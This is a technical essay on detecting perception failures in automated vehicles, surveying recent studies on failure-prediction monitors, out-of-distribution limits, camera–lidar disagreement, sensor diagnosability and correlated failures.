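All these measures require an output. A false negative has no box, so there is no score to calibrate or entropy to calculate. Sometimes the network produced a low-scoring candidate that the threshold removed, as on the dim street. In other cases, the software that deletes duplicate boxes merges two people walking side by side into one detection, or the network produces no candidate.

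Lowering the threshold recovers some of the weak candidates at the price of more false alarms, but it doesn't solve the problem. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a lidar detector called CenterPoint on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes. They kept every detection with a score above 0.1 and counted only road users in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15 per cent, the detector still missed at least one of them. (Their count includes objects that the detector reported more than three metres from the true position.)

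Yatbaz and colleagues also tried the detector's own confidence as a warning signal, raising the alarm when the highest score in a frame was low. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The confidence signal scored 0.436, worse than guessing. They think this is probably because frames with misses tend to be crowded, and the more objects a frame contains, the higher its best score will be. A frame in which the detector finds nine people with high confidence and misses a tenth therefore gets a low alarm value.

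When a detector loses an object between frames, the tracker predicts where the object should be, but only for a limited time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

Nine misses in a row are much more likely than they would be if each miss were independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. Whatever hid the stopped vehicle in one frame, such as low sun behind it, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the detector missed the vehicle in 10 per cent of frames, independently each time, it would miss it in all of a given nine frames only once in a billion cases. Until the ninth miss, the planner also receives a position that the tracker has predicted and no sensor has confirmed.

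### Inputs unlike the training data

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that meets a new type of road sign requiring it to stop. The new sign is the triggering condition, and the detector fails to recognise it because the training data contained nothing similar. Whether this is dangerous depends on the error. If the detector confuses the new sign with another that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

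Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch also give the example of electric scooters, which appeared on the roads after researchers had collected many of the common datasets. A detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. Because softmax scores add up to 1, a network without a "something else" class has to divide all its confidence among the classes it has, and it may give most of it to one class. The rider then enters the object list as an ordinary pedestrian with a high score, and the prediction software predicts movement at walking speed.

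Researchers call inputs that come from a different source than the training data *out-of-distribution*. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds. A dog on the road is a novelty for a network whose training classes do not include animals. In a covariate shift, snow, fog or a noisy image sensor changes how familiar objects look. In a semantic shift, the object belongs to a known class but has unusual attributes, such as a truck lying on its side, or people in winter clothes when the detector was trained in summer. Image denoising or a backup sensor can help against noise but not against a semantic shift, because the image of the overturned truck is already clear.

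A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. For example, a detector may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume but miss an ordinary pedestrian behind a parked car, even though its training images contain thousands of such pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions rather than how well it separates familiar data from unfamiliar data.

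### How runtime monitors work

A runtime monitor can examine a model at its input, inside the network or at its output.

*Input checks* test the image before the detector processes it. Simple versions compare its brightness and noise with typical values from the training set, and engineers have used such methods to find water droplets in camera images. More elaborate versions use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on images from the training set, it should reconstruct an unusual image badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. Both versions work independently of the detector, so they are easy to develop separately but contain no information about which images this particular detector handles badly.

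*Checks on internal activations* use the numbers that the detector computes between input and output. During development, engineers record these numbers for the training images. On the road, the monitor measures how far the current numbers are from the recorded ones, for instance from the nearest examples. Engineers can also train a second, small network to predict from the activations whether the detector has made an error. The activations reflect what the detector has extracted from the image, but engineers have to choose which layers to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement about which work best.

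*Output checks* use the scores or the boxes. The simplest is a threshold on the score. Others test whether successive outputs are consistent. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead cannot vanish within a tenth of a second, so a track that suddenly ends in the middle of the road deserves an alarm. This works only if the detector has found the pedestrian at least once. (Comparing the output with another sensor's does not have this restriction.)

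Score-based checks also have a mathematical weakness, which *CORE* (2026) explains for classifiers. The network computes its logits as Wz, where z is a list of several hundred or more features of the image and W is a fixed table of weights. There are usually far more features than classes, so z can change in many ways without changing Wz. An unfamiliar object whose features differ from a pedestrian's only in those ways gets the same logits, so no method that uses logits alone can tell the two apart.

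Checking the features directly avoids this problem but leads to another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that such methods test whether an image produces unusual features, not whether it comes from an unfamiliar source. A detector trained only to separate people from vehicles need not retain the details that distinguish a scooter rider from a pedestrian. Even if it does, the best way to measure distance between features depends on the unfamiliar objects, which the engineers don't have. The paper concludes that some of the resulting errors are irreducible.

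Another approach estimates how probable an image is under a statistical model of the training images and rejects improbable ones. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), these estimates can rank images wrongly because they are sensitive to low-level image statistics. A strange object on a smooth grey road may then be rated more probable than a familiar street with a lot of foliage.

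### Recent results on failure prediction

The 2026 studies mostly train monitors on the detector's own misses. Researchers run a trained detector on labelled images, mark each frame in which it missed something, and train a second network, the monitor, to predict these marks.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared this approach directly with out-of-distribution detection. The task was to flag images in which a YOLOv8 detector had missed at least one person. The monitor combines the detector's activations with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and flags the image when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in different directions. On 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929, while three standard out-of-distribution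 methods reached between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. This supports the recommendation to target errors directly, since most of the missed people appeared in the kind of images the detector had trained on.

The comparison favours the new monitor, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because it was trained on labelled failures and the three other methods were not. A better test is how many people the detector finds in the images that a monitor accepts. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of them. With the full method set to reject 5 per cent of the good images, it found 84.5 per cent. It found 83.7 per cent with a version, at the same setting, that used the same labels and the same two networks but replaced the comparison of directions with an ordinary classifier. Most of the gain therefore comes from the labels and the second network. The detector still missed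 about 15 per cent of the people in images that the monitor accepted as safe.

The results were much weaker on unfamiliar images. Across six collections that included cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent on average. In bad weather, it rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results.

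Results on driving data are less encouraging. The TRIM monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues computes five simple statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for each channel of selected layers in the lidar detector. A small network then processes these statistics over four successive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds. On nuScenes, the monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it used a single frame. The extra frames help a little, perhaps because objects often disappear gradually behind others.

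When Yatbaz and colleagues set the alarm to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, it also went off in 75.9 per cent of the frames without one. On the 6,019 test frames, these rates give about 872 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. Only 18 per cent of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15 per cent if the alarm went off on every frame. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 46 of the roughly 1,275 frames without one (3.6 per cent) would contain a miss. The alarm would go off in about four frames out of five, too often for a car to brake each time, and Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor only as one source of evidence among several.

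For cameras, Keser and Knoll (*LFA*, 2026) trained a monitor that learns how much weight to give each layer of the detector. With the detectors Faster R-CNN and DETR, it reached AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.91 on the KITTI driving images, but 0.72 and 0.80 on the larger and more varied BDD100K. Some apparent false alarms on KITTI occurred because human annotators had not labelled distant vehicles or a bicycle that the detector had found.

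Their best figure is for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, where the monitor missed 3.1 per cent of the frames in which the detector had made an error. A low miss rate is not enough to show that a monitor works well, because one that raised the alarm on every frame would miss none. Keser and Knoll do not report how many error-free frames set off the alarm, but their other figures imply that about 31 per cent of the alarms were false. For DETR on KITTI, the new monitor had the highest AUROC but missed 21 per cent of the error frames at its chosen threshold, while a simpler monitor that used only the last layer missed 6 per cent. A safety engineer has to choose one threshold, so the error rates at that threshold matter more than the AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

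These monitors all classify whole frames, so an alarm means that an object is probably missing from the list but does not show where the object is or whether it is in the car's path.

### Theoretical limits

Better methods and more data are not guaranteed to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In ordinary classification, if future inputs come from the same source as the training data, learning theory guarantees that under suitable conditions more examples bring a model as close as desired to the best one available, whatever that source is. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general no similar guarantee exists for recognising inputs from another source.

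If familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap, so that the same image can come from either, no rule can sort it correctly every time. Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for cases without overlap. The training data contains only familiar examples, which fit many different boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar. They showed that fully connected neural networks can learn the task without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers no practical assurance.

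Fang and colleagues identified conditions under which detection can be learned, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) replied that the theory was too pessimistic, given that existing methods perform reasonably well. It relaxed the definition of success from *uniform* to *non-uniform* learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of training examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every possible pair of sources, whereas non-uniform learnability requires only that the algorithm eventually succeed for each pair, and the number of examples can vary between pairs. Even non-uniform learnability is not guaranteed when the sources do not overlap, but it is under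 several additional assumptions.

The simplest of these is a gap, where every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some known distance τ. A monitor can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough, and the task is uniformly learnable.

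Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that current methods may work because real data and common benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort. This is plausible for a benchmark that contrasts street scenes with cartoons, but less so for an open road at night, where an image with a person in an unusual dark costume may differ in only a few pixel values from an image of the same road without her. The number of examples needed to cover a region can also grow exponentially with the number of values in each image, and a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million. Both sets of results concern unfamiliar inputs, and even a perfect detector of these would not flag an ordinary pedestrian whom the model misses.

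### Reliability by situation

If a model does not reveal its own errors, engineers can still measure how often it fails in given conditions and apply that record when the conditions recur. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate the model's reliability separately in each. Their calculation starts from r successes and s failures in a situation and adds the equivalent of two imaginary observations, one of each:

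expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the expected reliability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. As real observations accumulate, the imaginary ones matter less. Herd and colleagues applied this method to a YOLOv12 detector on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, counting each labelled person as a success or a failure.

| Situation | Persons found | Persons missed | Expected reliability | Uncertainty |
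|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The 22 people in fog hardly affect the overall figure, and such a small sample makes the fog estimate uncertain. Replacing the neutral starting assumption with a pessimistic or optimistic one moves the fog estimate between 0.22 and 0.28 but barely changes the daytime figure. Even without the detector's scores, these results give engineers good reason to exclude fog or to collect more data before allowing the car to drive in it, although they do not prove that the detector finds exactly a quarter of people in fog.

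Herd and colleagues also compute an overall figure by weighting each situation by how often it occurs. For persons this gives the same 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total, because it accounts for how little data there is in rare situations and how uncertain it is how common those situations are.

The method depends on assigning each observation to the right situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. There were so few real observations that even a small amount of relabelling had a visible effect. Dividing situations more finely also requires far more data, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations. The calculation treats missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing someone directly in front of the car, and it leaves out any situation nobody has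 defined.

The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. Herd and colleagues note that failures may instead cluster in conditions that the chosen situations do not distinguish, such as dark clothing at night. A failure rate averaged over everyone on clear nights would then understate how often the detector misses people in dark clothing.

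## What a different sensor can reveal

The detector's score of 0.3 depended on how much visible light the person in the dark coat reflected towards the camera. A lidar echo depends on how well her clothing reflects laser light, which is infrared in most automotive lidars, and a radar echo depends on how her body reflects radio waves. A coat that nearly hides her from the camera may affect neither the lidar nor the radar measurement, so a person who is unknown to the camera's detector, in Madala and Do's terms, can still be known to the vehicle.

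### Different measurements of the same object

The table shows how seven triggering conditions affect the signal that reaches each sensor. The entries follow from sensor physics and are not measured miss rates, since a detector can fail even when the signal is good, or succeed when it is poor.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Weak signal beyond the reach of headlamps and street lamps | No effect | No effect |
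| Glare from low sun | Overexposed pixels hide objects near the sun | Some added noise when the sensor points at the sun | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Droplets weaken real echoes and return false ones | Little effect |
| Dark clothing | Low contrast at night | Shorter range if the fabric also absorbs infrared | Little effect |
| Stationary object | No effect on a single image | No effect on the distance measurement | Echo shows the same speed as the road and the signs around it |
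| Glass | Light passes through or forms a mirror image | Pulses pass through or bounce away, so few echoes return | Weak or partial echo, depending on angle and coating |
| Distance | The object covers fewer pixels | Fewer pulses hit the object | Long range, but objects side by side merge |

Fog and glass impair both camera and lidar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) cites a joint risk analysis in which experts assessed the lidar data corresponding to hazardous camera images. The analysis identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both sensors.

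The row on stationary objects shows how a channel can lose an object after measuring it. A stopped car has the same speed relative to the radar as the road surface, bridges and signs. Radar software often discards echoes at that speed, because otherwise the car carrying the radar would brake for bridges. A stopped car can therefore return a strong echo and still be missing from the radar's object list.

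A lidar channel has a similar weakness. It needs its own learned model to identify a pedestrian, and that model has gaps in its training data. Even without the model, however, the lidar echoes show that something solid is 40 metres ahead.

### How often camera and lidar disagree

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes. They recorded which detectors found each of the 187,544 objects that human annotators had labelled. An object counted as found if the box predicted by a sufficiently confident detection and the labelled box, viewed from above, overlapped by more than 30 per cent of their combined area.

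The last column of the table follows from the others. It gives the share of the camera's misses that lidar found.

| Objects | Both (%) | Camera only (%) | Lidar only (%) | Neither (%) | Camera's misses found by lidar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 42 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 46 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 48 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 36 |
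| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 29 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 27 |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 72 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 54 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 43 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 24 |

The detectors disagreed about 31 per cent of the objects. Lidar found 42 per cent of the objects the camera missed, while the camera found 22 per cent of those lidar missed. Each sensor is most useful as a check on the other at close range. Lidar found almost three quarters of the camera's misses within 10 metres and about a quarter of those beyond 50 metres.

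The high number of misses partly reflects the scoring rule. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 70 centimetres square when viewed from above. If a predicted box of the same size lies 40 centimetres to one side, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) is only 27 per cent. The pedestrian then counts as missed, even though the prediction would still be a good reason to brake. Cao and colleagues say their labels separate misses from imprecise positions, but this rule counts some imprecise positions as misses. It probably penalises the camera more, because software has to estimate distance from its images.

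The share of pedestrians a detector is said to find can depend heavily on the rules for counting detections. Kuznietsov and colleagues also tested TransFusion-L on the nuScenes validation data, but they accepted any detection whose centre lay within two metres of the true position, and they used a lower confidence threshold. They counted 85 per cent of pedestrians as found, compared with 49 per cent under the rules of Cao and colleagues. The table is therefore better evidence of where the two sensors differ than of how often a car would fail to detect someone.

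### Which attributes explain the gap

The camera's strength is detecting small objects. The camera alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones but only 2.9 per cent of trucks. A cone reflects few laser pulses, while a camera at the same distance may still have enough pixels to recognise it. Of the five classes in the table, cones are the only one the camera found more often than lidar did.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the type of object, not its distance, determines which sensor works better, but their figures do not support so sharp a contrast. The difference between the camera's and the lidar's detection rates varies by about 24 percentage points across the five object classes and by 16 points across the four distance bands. They also stress that camera-only detections peak between 10 and 30 metres, where engineers usually expect lidar to be superior. However, the peak is small, at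 11.3 per cent compared with 10.4 per cent at closer range, and lidar-only detections were twice as common in the same band.

To separate the influences, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether both detectors, one of them or neither would find an object, given its distance, direction, type, size, visibility and number of lidar points. They then calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each attribute shifts the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which one could add the attributes. They did this separately for each distance band, comparing each object only with others in its band. Otherwise the calculation might have estimated how the prediction for a pedestrian 45 metres away would change if she had the hundreds of lidar points of a nearby truck.

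Within 10 metres, the number of lidar points had the most influence, at 36 per cent of the total. The object's type became more influential between 10 and 30 metres. Its size had the most influence between 30 and 50 metres, and its distance had the most beyond that. Attributes also reinforce each other, so an object that is both far away and covered by few lidar points is harder to detect than the two separate effects would suggest.

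Some combinations were distinctive enough to state as rules:

- When a cone or pedestrian had fewer than five lidar points, the camera alone found it in 54 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the exact rule.
- When a large object more than 50 metres away had between 5 and 20 points, lidar alone found it in 58 per cent of cases.
- When any object more than 50 metres away had fewer than five points, neither detector found it in 91 per cent of cases.
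- When a car less than 30 metres away had at least 50 points, both detectors found it in 89 per cent of cases.

A car cannot apply these rules to an object it has not detected, because it has no box in which to count the points. Cao and colleagues therefore also built a map that estimates how reliable each sensor is at every location around the car, based on distance, direction and the local density of lidar points. Adding this map to four existing fusion systems raised their mean average precision, a standard detection score, by 0.1 to 1.3 points out of 100, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The camera-only cases were the hardest to predict. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.45 for these cases and 0.81 for objects that neither detector found.

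The lidar's advantage also depended on direction. It was 7 percentage points in front of the car and 20 points behind it. Cao and colleagues suspect the cause is the rear camera's wider lens, which spreads the same number of pixels over a larger area. If they are right, the disagreement depends on how engineers equipped this car as well as on the physics of light and lasers.

The share of objects that only the camera finds also depends on the learned model. When Cao and colleagues replaced StreamPETR with FCOS3D, a weaker camera detector, this share fell from 13.7 to 6.4 per cent for pedestrians. The light that reached the camera was the same, so the difference came from how much the software could extract from it. Pedestrians still had a higher camera-only rate than cars with all three camera detectors the team tried, and on two other datasets, KITTI (11.2 against 3.8 per cent) and Waymo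 (14.8 against 5.1 per cent).

The data provide little evidence about most of the triggering conditions in the table. Cao and colleagues left out weather and lighting because nuScenes records them only for a whole scene, so they cannot explain why a detector found one pedestrian in a rainy frame and missed another. They also did not test radar or count false detections.

### What makes each sensor miss a pedestrian

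Kuznietsov and colleagues studied pedestrian detection in more detail, with three camera detectors and three lidar detectors. The camera detectors found 52 to 57 per cent of the pedestrians in the nuScenes validation data, and the lidar detectors found 63 to 85 per cent. For every pedestrian, the researchers recorded which detectors had found them, along with properties of the person and the scene such as distance, posture, speed, occlusion and rainfall. They then compared these properties with the misses using rank correlation, mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence), and Shapley values for a model trained to predict the misses.

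The camera detectors' misses depended mostly on how far away the pedestrian was, how large they appeared and how much of them was hidden. Posture and speed mattered more for the lidar detectors, which missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number and strength of lidar reflections vary with a person's pose. Another possible reason is that a motionless person's lidar points closely resemble those of a post.

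These results suggest where each sensor can detect people the other misses. Someone waiting at the kerb 15 metres ahead is relatively easy for the camera to detect and harder for lidar, while the reverse is true of someone walking 45 metres ahead. Occlusion made all six detectors worse, so neither sensor is a dependable check on the other when a person is half hidden by a parked van.

The three methods sometimes disagreed, especially for the lidar detector PointPillars. Its misses depended strongly on posture and speed according to mutual information, but much less according to the Shapley values, which were highest for the length of the pedestrian's box. The results for the other lidar detectors are more consistent. All of these results are statistical associations, and Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that they do not establish causes.

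Weather seemed to have little effect on the detectors, but no scene had fog or heavy rain, so a safety engineer can't use this result to argue that they work in bad weather. The lowest visibility was 6.3 kilometres, whereas fog usually means less than half a kilometre. Rainfall never exceeded 3.4 millimetres per hour, well below the usual threshold for heavy rain.

### From a conflict to a diagnosis

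In both studies, people had labelled the objects in advance, so the researchers knew which detections were right. A moving car has no such labels, but it can compare its channels with each other. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes how to do this in three steps.

The monitor begins by matching detections in two object lists from nearly the same moment. It keeps only objects in the area that both sensors cover, because a forward-facing radar, for example, cannot detect a cyclist behind the car. In their experiments, Antonante and colleagues also ignored anything more than five metres from a drivable lane. The monitor then pairs objects across the two lists so that the total distance between paired objects is as small as possible.

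Next, the monitor tests each pair of lists for three kinds of conflict. If the lists contain different numbers of objects, at least one channel has missed an object or reported one that is not there. If two paired objects are 2.5 metres or more apart, at least one position is wrong. If they have different classes, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", at least one class is wrong. If the camera misses a pedestrian and also reports a ghost elsewhere, the numbers are equal and the monitor may pair the real pedestrian with the ghost. The position test can still catch the conflict, but the monitor will record the error as a wrong position.

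A failed test shows that something is wrong, but not which channel is at fault. To find out, the monitor combines the results of several tests and looks for the smallest set of failures that would explain them all. The next table shows what it would find for a single pedestrian standing where camera, lidar and radar coverage overlaps.

| Channels that are wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
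|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Conflict | Conflict | Agree |
| Lidar | Conflict | Agree | Conflict |
| Radar | Agree | Conflict | Conflict |
| Lidar and radar, in the same way | Conflict | Conflict | Agree |
| All three, in the same way | Agree | Agree | Agree |

On the dim street, lidar and radar report a person and the camera does not. This matches both the second row, where only the camera is wrong, and the fifth, where lidar and radar both report a ghost in the same place. The monitor treats the camera as the faulty sensor because one failure is a simpler explanation than two. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't prove the camera is wrong.

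A car with only a camera and a lidar has just the first column of results. If the two sensors conflict, either could be wrong, and each explanation involves a single failure. The comparison shows that the car's description of the road contains an error, but not whether the person is real.

Designers do not need to foresee why a channel fails. Antonante and colleagues assume that designers know the possible failure modes, but these can be as general as "missed an object", and designers can add an "unknown" mode. A reflective costume that nobody anticipated can still cause two sensors to give conflicting outputs.

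### How many failures a system can identify

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, took the mathematics of such checks from research in the 1960s on computers with several processors that test one another. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than *t* modules are faulty. A module here can be a sensor or a piece of software. For *n* modules, this requires three conditions:

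- There are enough modules: n ≥ 2t + 1.
- At least *t* other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The first condition requires that most of the modules work. If half of the modules are wrong and agree with each other, the test results can look exactly as they would if the other half were wrong. Two modules therefore can't identify any fault with certainty, three can identify one, and five can identify two. The other conditions concern which modules test which. Five modules in a ring, each testing only the next, can identify only one fault, because only one other module tests each of them. The third condition excludes systems in which a large group of modules mostly tests its own members.

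A third channel can be something other than a sensor, such as a map. The worked example in the 2020 paper is a system that estimates the car's position from satellite navigation, cameras, lidar, motion sensors and a map. If the satellite fix places the car in a lake, the map exposes the error. A module can also check its own input. For example, software that estimates motion from images can check whether an image is almost black. A map is less useful for detecting pedestrians. It can show that there is a signpost where the disputed object stands, but it does not include people, so it cannot confirm that someone has stepped off the kerb.

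The example has 11 modules, which would be enough to identify five faults by the first condition alone, but it can identify only one. One group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group, and identifying two faults would require that group to test at least two.

Past measurements can add checks, because a car cannot jump sideways between two readings and a pedestrian cannot vanish. Antonante and colleagues considered three modules that each produce 100 results a second. The results from a single moment were enough to identify one fault. Combining three successive moments, with tests between them, raised the number to three.

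This gain is smaller than it looks, because the calculation counts each module at each moment separately. Three modules at three moments make nine results, and one module that is wrong throughout counts as three faults. Two such modules would count as six, more than the system can identify. Past frames therefore help more with brief errors than with a miss that lasts for many frames.

These guarantees also depend on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues calculated how many failures a larger system could identify with certainty under three assumptions. The system had a camera, a lidar, a radar and a fusion module, with 18 tests between their outputs.

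| Behaviour of the tests | Failures the system is certain to identify |
|---|---|
| A test reports a conflict whenever anything it checks is wrong | 5 |
| A test can overlook a problem only if everything it checks is wrong | 3 |
| A test can overlook any problem | 0 |

The assumption in the last row is the easiest to satisfy in practice, and Antonante and colleagues used it for one of the monitors in their experiments. A monitor that uses such tests may still work well most of the time, but it loses the mathematical guarantee.

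They also propose a probabilistic version, in which each test has some chance of catching a failure and some chance of a false alarm. If f_i is 1 when failure i is present and 0 otherwise, p_d,i is the chance of catching that failure and p_a,i is the chance of a false alarm, then

P(test passes) = Π_i (1 − p_d,i)^(f_i) × (1 − p_a,i)^(1 − f_i)

Suppose a test compares the camera's and lidar's lists of objects. It catches a miss by either sensor with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.05 for each. If only the camera misses a pedestrian, the formula gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 that the test passes. If both sensors miss her, it gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the test should almost always report a conflict. But the two lists would match, and the test would pass. The formula counts the second miss as another chance to catch an error, even though it can hide the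 first miss from the comparison.

### Results in simulation

Antonante and colleagues tested several monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator that supplied the true positions of all objects. They built ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road, and varied the time of day and the weather. They collected 1,650 sets of test results from these runs and kept 165 for the final evaluation.

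The probabilistic monitor performed best. In 93.3 per cent of cases, it correctly judged whether a possible failure was present. (The paper's text gives 96.7 per cent as the overall accuracy, but in its results table that figure covers only the modules' outputs.) A much simpler rule, which blamed the less reliable of the two modules whenever a test failed, reached 92.4 per cent. High accuracy is easy to reach because most of the possible failures are absent at any given moment. Antonante and colleagues report that the probabilistic monitor found 67 per cent of the failures that occurred, and 85 per cent of the failures it reported were real.

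The simple approach was better at the easier task of detecting that something was wrong without identifying what. Treating every failed test as a sign of failure gave the right answer in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the probabilistic monitor, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A car may not need the more complicated inference if it only has to detect when to drive cautiously.

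The most informative test was an additional scenario, absent from the monitor's training, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm and correctly identified the camera as the source of the error 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds, but the monitor had no control over the brakes.

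As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar detector missed it too. Because the camera and lidar detectors both showed an empty road, the tests passed and the alarm stopped for several metres, although the deer was still there. The alarm returned when the deer came back into the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would account for the fact that an object which has just left one sensor's view is unlikely to have disappeared.

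They repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. On average, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the test covered one animal on one straight road in a simulator, whose sensor signals are cleaner than a real car's.

### Silent agreement and harmless conflict

The deer shows that agreement between channels is weak evidence that they are right. Cao and colleagues found that 62 per cent of objects were missed by at least one of their two detectors. Both detectors missed half of these objects, which left no disagreement for a monitor to notice. Within 10 metres, where a miss is most dangerous, disagreements exposed 82 per cent of the objects missed by at least one detector. Two channels whose models learned from similar data can also agree on a wrong class, as the members of an ensemble can.

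The two detectors disagree too often to justify braking every time. The nuScenes frames contain about 31 labelled objects each, and the detectors disagreed on 31 per cent of them, or nearly ten per frame. False detections add to this number. In the tests by Kuznietsov and colleagues, between 27 and 31 per cent of the pedestrians the camera detectors reported did not match a real one, and such errors became more frequent with distance. If the camera reports a person 60 metres away and lidar does not, the camera may well be wrong.

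Many of these conflicts would not change how the car should drive. A traffic cone behind the car, a parked truck in a side street and a cyclist 80 metres away whose position differs by three metres can all trigger a test. Antonante and colleagues note that misplacing a car on the far side of a divided highway matters less than missing a pedestrian directly ahead, but their tests treat the two errors alike. They planned to add a measure of risk. It would have to account for the fact that the person in the dark coat is 40 metres ahead and walking into the car's lane.

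## When several sensors fail together

A camera's detector may miss a person in a dark coat on a dim street, but the car can still brake if another sensor channel detects her. How much safety the second channel adds depends on how often both miss the same person. If each misses one person in 10,000, multiplying the two rates gives one joint miss per 100 million people. This calculation is correct only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one channel doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other.

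### The probability of a joint failure

Suppose the car brakes whenever at least one of two channels reports a person, and each channel misses her with probability p. Let F₁ be 1 if the first channel misses her and 0 if it reports her, and define F₂ in the same way for the second channel. The product F₁F₂ is 1 only if both miss her, so its average, E[F₁F₂], is the probability of a joint failure. The covariance is the difference between this probability and the p² that independence would give:

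Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[F₁F₂] − p²

Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p), the variance of each variable, gives the correlation ρ. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for channels that always fail together. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two sensors each fail with probability p = 0.0001 and their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the probability that both fail together is one in 100 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about one in a million, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about one in 100,000.

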